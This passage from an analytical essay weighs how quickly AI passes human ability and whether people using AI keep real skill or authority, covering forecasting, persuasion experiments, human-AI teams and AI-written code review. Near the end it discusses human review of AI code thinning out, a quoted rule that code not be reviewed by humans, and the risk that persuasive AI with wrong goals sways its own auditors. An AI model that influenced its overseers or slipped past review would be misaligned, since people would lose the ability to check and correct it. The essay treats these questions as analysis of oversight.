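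Go programs crossed the range of human ability slowly, but the last part of the crossing made it look sudden. Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time to cross the full range at more than 30 years. Go programs had made little progress for long stretches before new methods arrived.

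AlphaZero is a better case for a quick crossing of the human range. In 2017 it went from random moves to beating the best existing chess engine within hours of training. But researchers had needed six decades to find a method that could do this. An estimate of how many years a crossing takes should include that research as well as the final training run, unless developers already have a method that works for general intelligence.

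### Language models since 2023

Language models give the most relevant test so far because a single model attempts many kinds of task. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places people and models on one scale, using published results from 30 technical and scientific tests. An average person scores 0.55, a well-educated person outside their field 1.54, a specialist 2.54, and a top performer, such as a medal-winning mathematician, 4.53.

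By this measure, the leading models passed the average person in December 2022, the well-educated generalist in February 2024 and the specialist in May 2025. The two steps between these levels are each about one point wide and took 14 and 15 months. The step from specialist to top performer is two points wide, and the lab projected that models would complete it around October 2027. Going from average person to top performer would then take just under five years, which is much longer than a day but much less time than it took in chess.

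The human scores on this scale are not very reliable. Most groups have only two to four results, and one of the generalists' scores comes from a single doctoral student. The lab also left out eight tests that are easy for most people and hard for models. With those tests included, the average person scored higher than the specialists, mainly because the two groups had taken different tests.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has more data on models but no human reference point. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for its o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model 167 in September 2026. The index rose by about nine points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about sixteen a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Progress was faster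 after 2024, but it did not come in one jump.

Single tests can give a very different impression. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

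The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, after an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections cannot explain much of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 percent on the full set would have equaled less than 9 percent on the sound problems.

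A rise like this can come from steady improvement. Suppose the odds of solving a problem, meaning successes divided by failures, grow by the same factor every month. A score that rose from 5 percent to 97.6 percent in 14 months would then reach 18 percent after three months, 48 percent after six and 79 percent after nine. Steady progress looks like a leap when a test's problems are about equally hard, because the model becomes able to solve all of them at about the same time.

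METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses tasks of very different lengths. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The time horizon doubled nearly six times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about once every five months.

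The horizon has limits as a measure. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, equivalent to five or six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon is also based on success half the time, which is far less than an employer would expect. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimates the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but says that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks therefore cannot show whether the newest models have kept to the trend.

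Models have also crossed the human range unevenly across skills. A later version of the human scale, from August 2026, uses four skills. Models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles they were above the average person but probably below specialists, and on long, independent tasks they were only just reaching the level of the educated generalist. These placements were uncertain, since some runs of the analysis put people in noticeably different positions. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) noted that AI was still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects.

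AI's uneven skills help explain why it has stayed within the human range for years. When a machine is far below people overall, they notice what it does best. Once it competes with them on whole jobs, its worst skill often decides the result, as long-term planning did for chess programs. Alexander doubts that a mix of superhuman and subhuman skills would so often happen to average out to a human level, and he is probably right that unevenness can't be the whole explanation.

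Another possible explanation for the slow crossing is how developers train language models. The models learn first from human writing, and ordinary people have written far more than geniuses have. Imitation can therefore bring a model to an ordinary level quickly, but going further requires other methods and more research. If so, the crossing was slow because of this kind of training, and a system that learned mostly from its own experience might cross the human range faster.

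### Why similar brains perform so differently

People's performance varies enormously even though their brains are alike. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

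Small advantages can multiply into gaps of this size. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper depends on about eight abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognizing a useful result and persisting through revisions. Someone 50 percent better at each would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). If that is right, a tenfold difference in output does not require a tenfold difference in any single ability.

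Large differences in ability among people may not mean that small changes to an AI's design would bring equally large gains. AI Impacts notes that harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people always carry some. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but adding a random part seldom makes it better. The differences among people may mostly reflect how many parts are slightly broken, which is little evidence of how hard it is to improve on the best working version. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, and the fastest finish a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre ones take.

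Alexander suggests that the brain may also be poorly suited to chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer to run only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of blocks in the game, but it performs only a couple of operations a second. People who are good at chess or arithmetic may have found a way to use more of the brain's real power, which would allow large gaps in ability between nearly identical brains.

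He also considers that the human range may be immense, on a scale that puts a mouse at 10, a chimpanzee at 20, the village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. Most of AI's progress would then happen within the human range. But evolution would have covered a huge distance in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares this to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

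### What ability brings people

The most intelligent people do better than average, but they are not generally the richest or most powerful. Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007) pooled many long-term studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between test scores and later income, which accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in income. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues matched the military test scores of some 59,000 Swedish men with their earnings. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

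The link is stronger in science. Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2008) followed people who had scored in the top 1 percent on a mathematics test before they were 13. Even among those who earned the same degrees, the higher scorers were more likely to publish scientific papers or obtain patents. So differences in ability still matter near the top of the range, at least where the work is mainly intellectual.

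Political power is less closely connected to ability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, used the same kind of Swedish test scores and found that politicians were clearly more able than the population they represented, though on average they were well short of the top. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) studied 379 mid-level managers and found that colleagues' ratings of their leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. These ratings don't measure results, but in most organizations people need their colleagues' support to rise.

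A weak correlation between ability and power is enough to explain why the most able people are not the most powerful. Suppose the correlation were 0.2, as it is between ability and income, and that ability and power both followed a bell curve. The most able person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in ability, so their expected power would be 0.2 × 4.75 = 0.95 standard deviations above average, ahead of only about 83 percent of people. By the same calculation, the most powerful person in a million would have an expected IQ of about 114.

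Who gains power also depends on birth, money, ambition, luck and the wish to rule at all. When Israel offered Einstein its presidency, a largely ceremonial office, in 1952, he declined, saying he lacked the aptitude for dealing with people. Von Neumann influenced American nuclear policy, but as an adviser and then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, so he depended on a government that other people ran. Rulers can hire able people, and even a genius has only one body and a limited number of working hours in a day.

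Yudkowsky's side can reply that people's brains differ too little in design for comparisons among people to settle the question. If everyone's brain is nearly the same, the modest power of geniuses shows only that a tiny lead in intelligence brings a modest advantage. Intelligence can correlate weakly with power within this narrow range and still have an enormous effect outside it, as with a chimpanzee, which has no chance of winning an election however ambitious or lucky it is.

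The reply is sound, but it also weakens the positive case, because a human range too narrow to show that intelligence doesn't bring power is also too narrow to show that it does. Human brains are similar in design, but people's abilities can differ greatly. In theoretical physics, Einstein's lead over most people was nearly as great as a person's lead over a chimpanzee, and it brought him fame and some influence but no control over anyone. An AI's lead would have to include the abilities that bring control, though an AI could also run as many copies at once and would not need to win an election.

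## Whether people using AI can keep up with AI

Even a genius has limited working hours, but anyone with a computer can use its speed and memory. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to keep people level with AI in most of the tasks that matter, including forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have since compared AI with some of the best human forecasters and persuaders, and hundreds of experiments have measured how well people and AI perform together.

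### Forecasting

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI with superforecasters. When it began in 2024, people were well ahead. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best language models. The models reached 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on some of the questions. In February 2026, professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus were still ahead of AI, but Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

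The gap on ForecastBench closed sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Many of those questions are about one-off events and call for judgement. The other questions are about data series such as share prices, and they suit AI better because the forecaster has to look up a lot of data.

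The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges the weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

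Neither side has clearly beaten the market. ForecastBench gives entrants the market's current price, so they could copy it. In an online forum post, Dominus (2026) counted 527 entrants by 11 August and found that none reliably did better than the price. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would still pass a 5 percent significance test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the price. These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that chance soon limits how accurate forecasters can be, although they may only show how hard it is to improve on a price that already combines many people's opinions.

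In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions were about events at most four months away. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

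The forecasting prediction has narrowly held so far. Nobody has shown that AI forecasts meaningfully better than trained people. If trained people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, AI should match them and then stop improving. But AI went from worse than the general public to level with superforecasters in about two years, so the fact that it has caught up is weak evidence that it will stop there.

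People probably remain better than AI at predicting what a decision would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before that article, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, and specialists still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters. These questions matter more for power than ordinary ones because anyone choosing a policy has to know its effects.

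Comparing accuracy also leaves out cost and time. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, a government that wanted answers to a thousand questions would pay more than $10 million for human forecasts or a few thousand dollars for AI forecasts. Even if the two are equally accurate, whoever relies on the AI can get forecasts far more often.

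### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, to measure how much ratings move when nobody tries to change them.

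| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's 4.1-point lead after coaching comes from an analysis that compares persuaders only with the AI in the same experiment. The AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points by the same method, so coaching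 narrowed the gap, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed matters in few real-world tasks. Persuasion by text is one of them, at least in a chat window where people could not paste in prepared answers.

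In the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Whether this refutes the second prediction depends on whether giving to charity goes against the donor's interest. In a narrow sense it does, since the donor ends up with less money. But many people want to help children and are glad to have given. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this objection to the earlier test with a £20 bonus. A better measure of self-interest is whether people would object to what they did if they understood how they had been persuaded. Few would object to having given 21 pence, while most would object to having given a stranger their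 bank password. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the donation low-stakes.

The prediction as worded therefore stands, but the reasoning behind it looks much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor thought trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion, and the AI went well beyond several groups of them. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the change in people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 for those the AI had persuaded, and from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect, for those persuaded by humans. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 to divide, and they gave about the same whether they had talked to the AI or to a canvasser. An AI that talked with the same people every week might keep the effect going, but nobody has tested that.

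### What a person adds to an AI

Chess players have the longest experience of working with machines stronger than they are. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and in 2005 two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. For some years, a person who knew which program to trust and when could beat programs playing alone, but that advantage disappeared as the programs improved.

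Most research on other tasks suggests that people make an AI's work worse when the AI is better than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI from before the current language models. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

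*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the analysis for generative AI using 420 newer papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70 percent of unassisted people if scores followed a bell curve. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

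That shortfall is probably somewhat exaggerated. When a person and an AI are about equally good, which one scores higher in a single experiment often depends on luck, and comparing the team with the luckier of the two makes the team look worse. AI agents also did the searching and reading for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies show the same pattern. Teams did better where the person and the AI took different parts of the job.

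A weaker partner can help only if their mistakes differ from the stronger one's. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work this out for forecasts. Let *g* be the stronger forecast, *f* the weaker one and *y* the outcome, and combine them as *g* + λ(*f* − *g*). With the best choice of λ, the average squared error falls by

*M*² / *A*

where *A* is the average of (*f* − *g*)² and *M* is the average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*). If the weaker forecaster's disagreements have nothing to do with the stronger one's mistakes, *M* is zero and the combination gains nothing.

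Suppose an AI's forecasts typically miss the best possible probability by 0.10 and a person's miss it by 0.20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best weighted average of their forecasts gives the person a fifth of the weight, and the avoidable squared error falls from 0.010 to 0.008. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the best average gives the person no weight. A person who reads the news through the same AI will tend to share its mistakes, so using AI more can leave people with less to add to its forecasts.

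Tiwari and colleagues tested the reverse case, where the machine is the weaker partner. The best of four older language models had 25 percent more error than the forecasts of markets, crowds and statistical models, yet adding the language models' forecasts to those forecasts cut their error by 3.35 percent. The gain was smaller where more people had taken part, and about half as large if the language models saw the existing forecast first. This suggests that when an AI outperforms people, it helps to ask them for their opinion before they see its answer.

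Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied what people do when they have access to an AI's answer. She put 78 people in Berkeley, California, in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, to forecast real events that people were betting on. People without AI had a Brier score of 0.147, while the models alone averaged 0.055 (lower is better).

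Of the 42 people with a model, 24 mostly adopted its answers and scored 0.104, where lower is better. Nine used it to confirm a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, which is worse than saying 50 percent every time. Another nine argued with the model and looked for what it might have missed. They scored 0.038, better than every model and close to the market's 0.035. The 42 averaged about 0.136, close to the score of people without AI, but only because the nine who confirmed their own guesses did so badly. The typical person with a model did clearly better than people without one, but still had nearly twice the error of the models alone.

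Ming calls this a pilot, and its results are tentative. She sorted people by how they had worked only after the fact, and teammates discussed the same questions, so the nine successes may have come from a few teams. The participants were not trained forecasters, so the results do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Curiosity, humility about one's own views and skill at seeing other people's perspectives predicted success with the model better than reasoning ability did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Ming's nine successful participants show how that could work, but most people did not use the model that way.

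### Who checks the code

Software shows what happens when AI produces more than people can check. In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

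The company approached its target in the tenth month. Output per developer rose by about 12 percent when developers started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. People increasingly approved changes without comment. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

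Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before. Human review may have been catching few of the mistakes that lead to an undo, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. Or the damage may take longer to appear. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, which can leave problems for later. The same paper quotes the company StrongDM's instruction to its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

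Reviewers also seem to pay less attention to code that people wrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. The rate for those with no trace of AI fell to about the rate for AI-written ones. Reviewers may have commented less because automated tools had already made the obvious points, but reviewer fatigue would produce the same decline.

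### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to limit AI's power because organizations change slowly. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, and failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly.

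He and colleagues studied a company that faced such limits even in favourable conditions. It paid for AI tools without usage caps and encouraged experiments, but its gains still took ten months. They were concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest. Reviewers also had to check the output, and their number did not grow with it.

But the limit lasted only as long as the company kept it. Where people were the bottleneck, the company moved their work to machines and measured success only by the extra output. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected this wherever a person must approve everything. It also means that slow adoption protects human control only while organizations still need people, because removing people to relieve a bottleneck speeds up an organization and reduces human control over it.

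Adoption can be quick when a buyer can act on an answer without involving others. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says that hedge funds are the quickest to buy because they move fast when they see a chance of profit. A fund that buys a forecast doesn't have to redesign a factory or retrain a hospital's staff, and its competitors have a strong reason to buy forecasts too.

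### Skill, authority or neither

People working on a task with AI may add skill, only authority, or neither. They add skill if their involvement improves the result. They add only authority if they don't improve the result but can still reject it, stop the work or change its purpose. They add neither if the outcome would be the same without them. Which case applies now depends on the task.

| Task | What people add now | Reason |
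|---|---|---|
| Choosing chess moves | Neither | Programs play better alone |
| Forecasting events a few months ahead | Skill from a minority, otherwise mostly authority | Ming's best nine beat the models, but most people trailed them |
| Forecasting what a policy would cause | Probably skill | AI was still behind the best superforecasters |
| Persuading strangers by text | Only authority | AI did better alone, but people chose the cause |
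| Changing old or complicated software | Skill | AI raised output there very little |
| Reviewing AI-written code | Increasingly only authority, and neither where companies forbid it | Approvals without comment, and StrongDM's rule |
| Open-ended AI research | Skill | Agents could not yet do it alone in two case studies |

These placements are judgements, and some could change within months. The line between skill and authority also depends on the person, since a superforecaster may improve a forecast that an untrained user would make worse.

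Authority is useful only if the people who hold it can tell when to use it. A company could test this by planting faults in the code its reviewers see, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test baggage screeners. If the reviewers approved nearly all the faults, they would be adding neither skill nor authority in practice.

Persuasive AI makes it harder for people to keep their authority. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it. People in their experiments were also poor at noticing false claims, and said they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The AI lost its advantage when it had to write short messages slowly, which suggests that overseers could protect themselves by requiring short reports and taking time over them. But they would then get through less work, and competitors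 might not accept the same delay.

The chimpanzee comparison fits only when people add neither skill nor authority. Chimpanzees contribute nothing to human decisions about their forests and can't veto them. People already add neither to a chess program's moves, but this does them no harm because they decide whether to play and can switch the program off. The comparison would fit if people added neither skill nor authority to decisions about who controls weapons, money, computing power and the AI itself. People who add only authority are more like a monarch who signs what the ministers have drafted. Some monarchs have stopped a bad law by refusing to sign it, and others lost the power to refuse because they went so long without using it.
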